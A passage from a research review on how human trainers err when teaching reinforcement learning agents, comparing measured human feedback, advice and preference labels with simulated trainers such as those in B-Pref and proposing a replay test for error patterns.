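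The scale was part of the problem. The researchers gave the average response time a score of 1 and the longest response by any participant a score of 0, so one very slow answer could make all the others look quick. A scale fitted to each person might separate the two kinds of advice better.

### Faces

Software that tracks small facial movements did worse. The researchers excluded seven participants because their beards made the tracking unreliable. In the third part, people's faces moved significantly more when they sorted unfamiliar objects than familiar ones, but the medians were 0.03 and 0.02. With the resulting scores, most advice would have counted as certain. The second part showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant. After watching the recordings, the researchers still thought that facial expressions were related to uncertainty and that a better measure might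 detect it.

Scherf, Gasche and colleagues later tested this more thoroughly in *Are You Sure?* (2024). They asked 27 people which of two fruits was heavier or which of two briefly shown images contained more dots. A person or a robot asked the fruit questions, and a tablet showed the dots. After each answer, participants rated how certain they were. The researchers trained classifiers to predict these ratings and tested each on a person whose data was left out of its training.

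| Basis for the prediction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Response time, face, gaze, head movement and speech | 72.5% |
| Response time alone | 71.3% |
| Human observers watching the recordings | 69.6% |
| Speech alone | 62.5% |
| Face alone | 56.3% |

The best classifier was wrong 27.5% of the time, compared with 5% in LUNAA's simulation. Even human observers, who saw each answer but didn't know the question, were far less than 95% accurate. Nearly all of the classifier's accuracy came from response time, and adding the other cues did not improve it significantly.

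Accuracy varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. Response time alone predicted one participant's certainty 88.8% of the time and another's only 62.9%. Predictions from the face were right 47.2% of the time for the first participant and 82.0% for the second. Scherf and colleagues suggest calibrating the system for each person, which would mean first collecting examples from that person.

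People may also reveal less to a robot. Participants felt significantly less observed by the robot than by the human questioner (average ratings of 3.15 and 5.04 out of 7), and some facial movements linked to uncertainty were weaker with the robot. However, the classifier's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of error, because trainers can feel certain about wrong answers. The classifier's published averages imply that it flagged about 68% of uncertain answers and wrongly flagged about 23% of certain ones. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a trainer feels certain about half of her mistakes. The classifier would then flag about 46% of all her mistakes and let 54% pass as certain advice. That is slightly worse than the level at which LUNAA learned more slowly in simulation than an agent without advice. If she felt certain about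 nearly all of her mistakes, as people probably did when they sorted by color, the cues would be almost useless.

### Do people's errors cluster on their own?

LUNAA's sorting experiment is direct evidence that people can be right in some states and often wrong in others. The same participants gave both good and bad advice, so differences between trainers can't explain the pattern. But the researchers deliberately misled participants about color and chose weight limits likely to contradict their intuition. The results therefore show that a false belief produces clustered errors, but not how often people hold such beliefs in ordinary tasks.

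REPaIR's simulation assumed that errors cluster in particular states, and a program chose those states at random. Other simulated trainers make clustered errors because of their own training. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), artificial trainers that had specialized in one way of doing a task performed better themselves but had learned little about states outside their usual route, so they gave poor advice when a learner strayed from it. A human expert may have the same weakness, but the study involved no human trainers.

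The 2019 study also let the learner ignore a share of the advice, which increased its reward when some of the advice was wrong. The learner did not distinguish good advice from bad, so it would also have ignored some of a specialist's advice in the states she knew best.

Some indirect evidence suggests that human errors cluster naturally. The 2024 study by Scherf and colleagues cites earlier research in which people were less certain when decisions were difficult, and less accurate when they were uncertain. That would concentrate errors in hard states. But people may not repeat the same wrong answer in those states, because someone who is guessing may change her mind.

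A simple test on existing kinds of data could settle whether a trainer's errors are concentrated in particular states. A trainer who is right 70% of the time should agree with her earlier answers 58% of the time if her errors are random and independent. A higher figure would mean she is more accurate on some items than on others, and 100% would mean she always repeats her mistakes.

The test requires measuring accuracy and self-agreement in the same people. Yu, Aronson and colleagues measured 76% self-agreement, so their trainers didn't always repeat themselves, but we can't tell whether the errors cluster in particular states without also knowing how accurate the labels were. The virtual dog studies measured accuracy, but with different people and a different task.

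In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021), Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz combined REPaIR with work on inattentive trainers, reasoning that people have short attention spans and also misunderstand tasks. In *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* (2023), they proposed using predictions of the agent's progress to deal with wrong feedback. Researchers still need to test whether errors cluster in particular states when the task isn't designed to mislead people.

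*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), a study with people, questions the common assumption that they can accurately predict whether a robot needs correcting. It examines how their corrections depend on the robot's competence and on how easily they can read its intentions from its movements. If hard-to-read movements cause more mistakes, errors will cluster around them even when the trainer understands the task perfectly. The robot could then reduce those errors by moving more clearly, without discounting the trainer's feedback.

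## Simulated trainers given more human-like faults

Some researchers give their simulated trainers faults besides random errors, such as short-sightedness or a preference for praise. This makes a simulation more realistic only if people have the same faults to about the same degree, so researchers have to compare the simulated trainers with human ones.

### Seven ways in which trainers differ

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for building simulated trainers. It lists seven characteristics of human trainers and suggests how to program each one.

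| Characteristic | Meaning | Suggested program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the trainer's input fits the situation | Gives wrong answers with a set probability |
| Availability | How often the trainer responds in time | Stays silent with a set probability |
| Concept drift | The trainer and the agent come to pursue different goals | Changes the importance of its objectives over time |
| Reward bias | A preference for praise or for criticism | Draws feedback from a lopsided distribution |
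| Cognitive bias | Preconceptions about the agent, and a habit of advising only on familiar matters | Uses a partly trained agent as the trainer |
| Knowledge level | Broad or narrow knowledge, which may grow during training | Advises only in part of the environment |
| Latency | The time before the input arrives | Delays the reward with a set probability |

The list covers all four ways in which human errors can differ from random flips. Latency is delay, concept drift is a form of drift, reward bias can produce biased errors, and preconceptions and gaps in knowledge can produce clustered errors. But some of the suggested programs simulate milder faults than people have. People who respond in real time give every label a little late, but the program delays only some labels. A program that advises only in part of the environment gives no advice elsewhere, where a person might give bad advice.

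The paper's own experiment simulates only accuracy and availability, which correspond to C and L. A Q-learning agent learned Mountain Car with each of 36 simulated trainers, whose accuracy and availability ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 20. (The six with an availability of 0 never gave feedback, so they were identical.) The program approved of actions that accelerated the car in the direction it was already moving. Approval added 1 to the agent's reward and disapproval subtracted 1.

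The team ran each trainer 100 times. Performance fell quickly as accuracy dropped, with the largest loss at 40%, where most of the feedback was wrong. More frequent feedback helped, with diminishing returns. It also made inaccuracy less harmful, as one would expect of random errors, which cancel out as labels accumulate.

Bignold and colleagues suggest that researchers can use such a series instead of measuring people's accuracy first. If they know how well the agent does at each accuracy level, they can infer how it would do with a person at that level. This works only if the person's errors are as scattered as the program's. A person who is right 80% of the time but always wrong about when to turn the car around may be a much worse or much better trainer than the simulated one with the same score.

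The team also adopts three principles from research on spoken dialogue systems. A simulated trainer should do only what a real trainer would do, should be able to do everything a real trainer might do, and should vary as people do, including some odd behavior. The 36 trainers don't fully meet the second principle, because none of them responds late, praises too much or changes its standards. Bignold and colleagues offer the experiment only as an illustration. They say that simulated trainers can't replace people and that researchers still need to compare the two in more complex tasks.

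### Twenty people and a car in a valley

The same team had already measured how people train a Mountain Car agent. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) recruited 20 university students with no machine learning experience, ten to give feedback and ten to give action advice. All were first told how to solve the task. Participants had half a second per step to press a key, and they could lengthen or shorten this window. They stopped when they thought the agent had learned the task or when they got tired.

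Mountain Car has a known solution, so the researchers could check everything the participants told the agent. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by the same team, gives the averages.

| | Feedback | Action advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 94.9% |
| Availability | 26.9% | 47.3% |

The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in availability is less certain (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant, but they set their threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05, citing the small number of participants. That threshold equals the p-value of another of their comparisons, which suggests they chose it after seeing the results.

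An accuracy of 48.5% would mean people judged actions slightly worse than chance, minutes after hearing the solution. In the virtual dog studies, volunteers' feedback was right about 92% of the time. The participants probably weren't as confused as the figure suggests. Bignold and colleagues think many labels arrived one step late. Late advice does little harm in this task, because the best action rarely changes from one step to the next. But an untrained agent acts almost at random, so feedback meant for one action is a poor guide to the next.

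A rough calculation supports this explanation. On average, 66% of the participants' feedback was positive. Suppose every label were unrelated to the action it was applied to, and the agent chose evenly among its three actions, one of which was right. Praise would be correct a third of the time and criticism two-thirds of the time, for an overall accuracy of about 45%. If half of the agent's actions were right, overall accuracy would be 50%. The measured accuracy lies between these two figures.

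Given the averages, the published test statistic also implies that accuracy within each group typically varied by only about seven percentage points, so a few very inaccurate trainers can't explain the low average for feedback. A cause that affected everyone, such as the half-second window, fits better. The researchers could have tested this by moving each label back one step and recalculating accuracy.

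The study also gives some evidence on whether errors cluster when nobody has misled the trainers. Wrong advice was most common in the middle of the range of states, where the best action changes direction. Bignold and colleagues again blame late responses, since the participants knew that the car had to turn around. Wrong feedback had no obvious pattern across states, as expected if it depended mainly on what the agent did next.

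Participants gave more feedback in states that the agent reached only after it had learned to drive well, whereas an oracle with a fixed L would be equally likely to give feedback in every state. Everyone who gave feedback praised more than they criticized. Praise made up 57 to 100% of their feedback, and the average of 66% is close to the 70% in Sophie's Kitchen.

### Turning the measurements into a program

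As planned, Bignold and colleagues used these findings to build more realistic simulated trainers in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Its "realistic" trainers have the accuracy and availability in the table above. The "optimistic" trainers are always right and always available, and the "pessimistic" ones have half the accuracy and availability of the realistic ones.

The simulated trainer uses only these two averages from the human participants. It makes errors with a fixed probability in every state, so it leaves out their surplus of praise, their mistakes around the turning point and their probable delay. These omissions matter most for feedback. If the participants' labels were mostly correct but late, an agent could recover them by shifting them back in time. The simulated trainer instead gives labels that are wrong at random about half the time, and no agent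 can recover anything useful from those.

The program's wrong action advice may do more harm than people's did. A person who is slow to turn the car around wastes a step or two when the car has almost stopped anyway. The program is just as likely to give wrong advice halfway up a slope, where the car loses momentum it needs. An agent that stored this advice and always followed it learned quickly at first but eventually got stuck, because it had collected too much wrong advice. The researchers solved the problem by having the agent follow stored advice 80% of the time at first and 5% less often after each attempt.

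With the realistic feedback trainer, an agent that stored its feedback learned faster than one without a trainer, although more than half of the feedback was wrong. If the program flipped labels at random, the roughly 117 labels the agent received per run would together carry less than a tenth of a bit of information about which actions were good. In that case, the improvement must have come from something else, such as the way extra rewards changed the agent's exploration. The program's errors may instead have been milder than flips. Either way, the result is weak evidence that people's feedback would have helped.

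The pessimistic feedback trainer is also an odd model of a bad human trainer. Halving 48.5% gives an accuracy of about 24%, which describes someone who is usually wrong. If the agent reversed the labels, each would provide about 0.2 bits of information, far more than the realistic trainer's. The agents didn't reverse them, and they failed to solve the task.

Some of the paper's other simulated trainers have limited knowledge, one of the seven characteristics the team had left out of its earlier experiment. Some advise only on the left slope, for example, and others only at the bottom of the valley. Agents with a trainer who advised only at the bottom ended up driving worse than an agent without a trainer. The researchers think these agents kept following stored advice for too long.

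### Choosing between two clips

Comparing two recorded clips removes most of the time pressure that probably spoiled feedback in Mountain Car. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two clips, each one to two seconds long, showed better behavior. People could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. A neural network learned from these answers to estimate a reward for every step, and the agent learned to maximize the total estimated reward.

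The network assumes that people usually prefer the clip with the higher total reward, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. If R₁ and R₂ are the estimated totals, then

P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Under this formula, people would almost never make a mistake when one clip was much better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This limits the probability of choosing the better clip to 95%, however obvious the choice.

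The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The human labelers were mostly contractors, who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. A synthetic oracle, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward, provided a second set of labels. On the robotics tasks, the researchers compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones.

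Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones. In the least efficient case, 700 human labels were worth about as much as 350 from the oracle. A label that is wrong at random 11% of the time carries half as much information as a perfect one, so random errors at that rate could roughly imitate the least efficient human labels.

Human labels did significantly better than perfect synthetic ones on the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. No error rate could make a simulated trainer reproduce that result. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this apparently guided the agent better than the bonus for standing upright in the task's own reward. An oracle with the same instruction might have done as well. But an agent trained by people also beat one trained on the game's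 real score in Enduro, a racing game in which the agent rarely overtakes another car by chance. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

In both tasks, some of the human answers that helped the agent would have counted as errors against the true reward. The Pac-Man volunteers had a similar advantage when they approved of winning moves that the oracle rejected. A simulated trainer whose errors are all random can't reproduce this.

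On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap came from labeling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and the uneven pace of their work. When many labels arrive in a short time, they cover only the narrow range of behavior the agent shows at that time. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to understand.

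These comparisons are less certain than the curves suggest. Each synthetic result averages five runs (three for Atari), but each human result comes from a single run. An agent's score can vary a lot between runs, so luck may explain some of the differences. Because time was short, one of the researchers, who presumably knew what the method needed, labeled Reacher and Cheetah, two of the eight robotics tasks. On a third task, Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor did not follow the usual labeling schedule.

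### Five faults in one program

The synthetic oracle of Christiano and colleagues made no mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered such a trainer unrealistic and built a benchmark around a program with adjustable faults. For each pair of clips, the program first checks whether to skip the question and then whether to call a tie. If it does neither, it chooses a clip with this probability:

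P(A preferred to B) = e^(β × R_A) / (e^(β × R_A) + e^(β × R_B))

Here R is a weighted total of the true rewards in a clip of H steps:

R = sum over steps t of γ^(H − t) × reward at step t

The rationality constant β sets how reliably the program picks the better clip. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach perfect accuracy. When the discount factor γ is 1, all steps in a clip count equally. A lower γ makes the program short-sighted by giving less weight to the beginning of the clip. The program also reverses its answer with probability ε, to imitate an accidental slip.

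An invented example shows what each fault does. Clips A and B both last ten steps. A earns 1 point on each of its first six steps, B earns 1 point on each of its last four, and all other steps earn nothing. A is therefore better, with 6 points to B's 4.

| Simulated trainer | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always A |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A 88% of the time |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A 90% of the time |
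| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Always B, because the weighted totals are 3.07 and 3.44 |
| Skip | Skips if neither total reaches a threshold | No answer if the threshold is above 6 |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | A tie if the threshold is above 2 |

The stochastic trainer and the mistake trainer look almost the same here, but they differ when the totals are close. If the totals were 6 and 5.8, the stochastic trainer would choose A only 55% of the time, while the mistake trainer would still choose it 90% of the time. The stochastic trainer's errors therefore fall mostly on pairs where a wrong answer matters little, whereas the mistake trainer flips answers at random, as in the standard oracle.

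Only the short-sighted trainer makes the same mistake every time she sees the same pair. Asking her again would not correct it, and an agent that learned from her would undervalue a good start. None of the trainers responds late, changes her standards or misunderstands part of the task.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle and with the trainers that skipped questions or called ties, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake trainers. On the four-legged walking task, the trainers that skipped questions or called ties even produced better results than the oracle. Some apparent human weaknesses may therefore be useful, perhaps because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips exaggerates a trivial difference.

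The benchmark does not establish how closely these trainers resemble people. Lee and colleagues base the faults on general ideas about human irrationality and don't present settings such as γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 as measurements. They ran the benchmark with simulated trainers because they considered testing with people too slow. They concede that each fault alone may not match human behavior exactly. A researcher could combine several faults but would still have to choose their settings.

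Some of those values would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could show people pairs of clips with the same total reward, one with its best moments at the start and the other at the end. If people preferred the clip with the better ending, the size of the preference would give an estimate of γ. Repeating some obvious comparisons would show how often people make mistakes.

Later researchers have adopted the trainers from *B-Pref* as a standard set. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences, uses its definitions of the oracle and the mistake, skip, equal and short-sighted trainers. Using the same trainers makes results easier to compare between papers, but if γ = 0.9 exaggerates how short-sighted people are, many papers will share the error.

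### Labels from crowds and copies of one person

Studies disagree on whether methods perform better with human or synthetic preferences. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, one method did much better with human preferences, while Christiano and colleagues usually found a small advantage for synthetic ones. The choice of annotators may explain part of the disagreement. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) warns that when human labels replace synthetic ones, the experimental set-up and the number of annotators can significantly change the final performance.

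If so, a comparison between one crowd and one program is evidence about that crowd under those conditions. Ten careful annotators who were given a good explanation of the task might match the program even if a hundred hurried ones did not. A fair test would need several crowds, just as the Pac-Man comparison needed more than one oracle.

*Uni-RLHF* makes such tests more practical. It provides a platform for collecting several types of feedback, large sets of reusable crowdsourced labels, and standard learning methods to train on them. Two teams can compare their methods on the same labels without recruiting anyone. If a task also has an engineered reward, researchers can study how often the crowd disagreed with it and in which cases.

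GUIDE, the 2024 method that assumed the same delay for all 50 participants, fits a model to the feedback of the person training the agent. When that person stops, the model continues the training as a simulated trainer based on one real person instead of a list of general faults.

Random errors in the trainer's labels mostly average out, so the model could become much more accurate than the trainer. But it will learn any mistake the trainer makes consistently and repeat it for as long as training continues. If the trainer's standards rise during the session, the model may learn an average of the old and new standards unless it gives recent labels more weight.

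A copy of a human trainer that removes the trainer's random errors is good for training an agent but would be a poor substitute for the trainer in an experiment. Because the copy would be too consistent, a method that looked reliable with it might fail with the trainer. To restore the errors, researchers would have to measure how often the trainer contradicts herself and add that much randomness to the copy's answers.

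### Checking simulated people against real ones

Recent work on AI assistants offers better ways to check how realistic simulated people are. These studies involve users who need help with a task, not trainers, so their results don't show how realistic any simulated trainer is, though their methods could still be useful for checking them.

In *Interactive Visual Gym*, a language model plays a person cooking in a simulated kitchen with an assistant's help. The program makes this user repeat a step, forget one or choose a wrong ingredient at scheduled points. It also varies the user's skill, speed, trust in AI and tolerance of interruptions. The researchers had 45 people do the same kind of cooking and compared their behavior with the simulated users' on ten measures, where 1 would be a perfect match.

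| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Requests for guidance | 0.98 |
| Length of remarks | 0.89 |
| Disagreement with the assistant | 0.88 |
| Ignored interruptions | 0.82 |
| Efficiency of actions | 0.82 |
| Acceptance of suggestions | 0.77 |
| Task success | 0.56 |
| How often the user speaks | 0.05 |
| Responsiveness | 0.05 |
| Doing several things at once | 0.00 |

The same simulated users were almost perfect on one measure and very poor on another, so calling them "realistic" in general would mean little. A simulated trainer could likewise judge each action sensibly but have a completely wrong L.

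The researchers also report that the scheduled mistakes cover the types of error that people made in the kitchen, such as omitted steps and ingredients in the wrong order. This check is useful, but it doesn't show whether the mistakes match people's in frequency or timing, which matter more for a simulated trainer.

Results also depend on which language model plays the user. The same small assistant completed 33% of its cooking tasks in time when one version of Google's Gemini Flash played the user and 64% when a newer version did. This difference was several times larger than the improvement from training the assistant. Results from an experiment with only one simulated user may therefore depend more on that user than on the system being tested.

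Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, asked whether measures of realism can detect an unrealistic user at all. Their simulated users replay real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on things like web apps and documents. The researchers deliberately added one of ten faults to a simulated user. For example, it approved broken work, pursued a different goal, stopped too early or favored a particular agent. They then compared its score with that of an unaltered simulated user in the same session:

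d = score of the unaltered user − score of the faulty user

A good measure should give a positive d for most sessions. The researchers counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a set reliably gave the faulty user a lower score. Sets of measures adapted from three earlier studies detected six, five and six of the ten faults. All three sets missed favoritism towards one agent, even though it changed the agents' rankings. The sets' combined scores were higher for users that approved broken work than for unaltered users.

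Zhou and colleagues propose measures at three levels. They check whether the simulated users rank agents in the right order, whether the users as a group behave like real people, and whether each one keeps the goals, constraints and personality of the person it represents. Together, the measures detected all ten faults, but this test somewhat favored them because the researchers had designed them after seeing which faults earlier measures missed. When the researchers applied the new measures to six simulators on 351 real sessions, no simulator was best at all three levels.

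The same method would work for simulated trainers. Researchers could take several trainers that are each correct 70% of the time, but whose errors are random, biased, late or clustered, and test whether a measure of realism can tell them apart. A measure that compared only their accuracy and availability with people's, the two properties the realistic Mountain Car trainers were designed to match, could not.

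### Replaying the same number of errors

Researchers could also test directly whether the pattern of human errors matters, without building a realistic simulated trainer. They would replay people's recorded labels to an agent, then replay them again with the same number of errors scattered at random:

1. Record every action, label and response time while people train an agent on a task with known good actions.
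2. Mark each label as right or wrong and count each person's errors.
3. Make a second version of each person's labels by correcting all the errors and then flipping the same number of labels at random. Leave the actions, the silences and the total number of labels as they were.
4. Train new agents on both versions, repeating the random flips many times, and compare the agents' average scores person by person.

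A third version with every error corrected would show how much the errors cost altogether.

The test could detect the effect of how a trainer's errors are arranged, as the invented trainer who always misjudged the same ten state-action pairs on the nine-square board shows. With five labels per pair, an agent that follows the majority gets all ten pairs wrong. If her 50 errors are scattered at random, it gets only about five or six pairs wrong, even though C is the same.

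If the agents score about the same on both versions, random flips are a good enough model of people for that task and learning method. If the agents do worse with the original labels, experiments with random flips make the method look more robust than it is. The agents could also do better with the original labels, such as when people mostly make mistakes where either action would work about equally well.

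Limiting how the errors are scattered would show which of their features matters. To test for bias, researchers could keep the numbers of wrongly praised and wrongly criticized actions the same and change only where those errors fall. Any remaining difference must come from clustering or timing. Moving errors only between labels for the same state would preserve the clusters but remove drift. To test for delay, researchers could first shift every label back by the person's typical response time and recount the errors.

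The scattered version of the Mountain Car feedback would leave an agent almost nothing to learn, but an agent that credits feedback to earlier steps, as TAMER does, might learn a good deal from the original labels. If it did, the two versions would lead to opposite conclusions about whether to listen to the same people.

Because a recording can't respond to the agent, the test would miss any effect of people changing their feedback as the agent improves. It also needs an answer key that includes every good action, and enough human errors for their arrangement to matter. The virtual dog's trainers made so few errors that scattering them might change little.

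Several studies have run part of this test. Cederborg and colleagues replayed 26 people's Pac-Man labels to new agents, but they compared those labels with the labels of an oracle that made different errors, and they didn't count the people's mistakes. Scherf and colleagues replayed people's advice about sorting objects to compare two learning methods, but they didn't scatter the wrong advice at random. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* gave its simulated trainers the accuracy measured in people and scattered the errors at random, but it didn't train the same agents on the people's original labels. None of these studies trained agents both on people's original labels and on the same labels with the errors scattered at random, and it is unclear whether any other study has.
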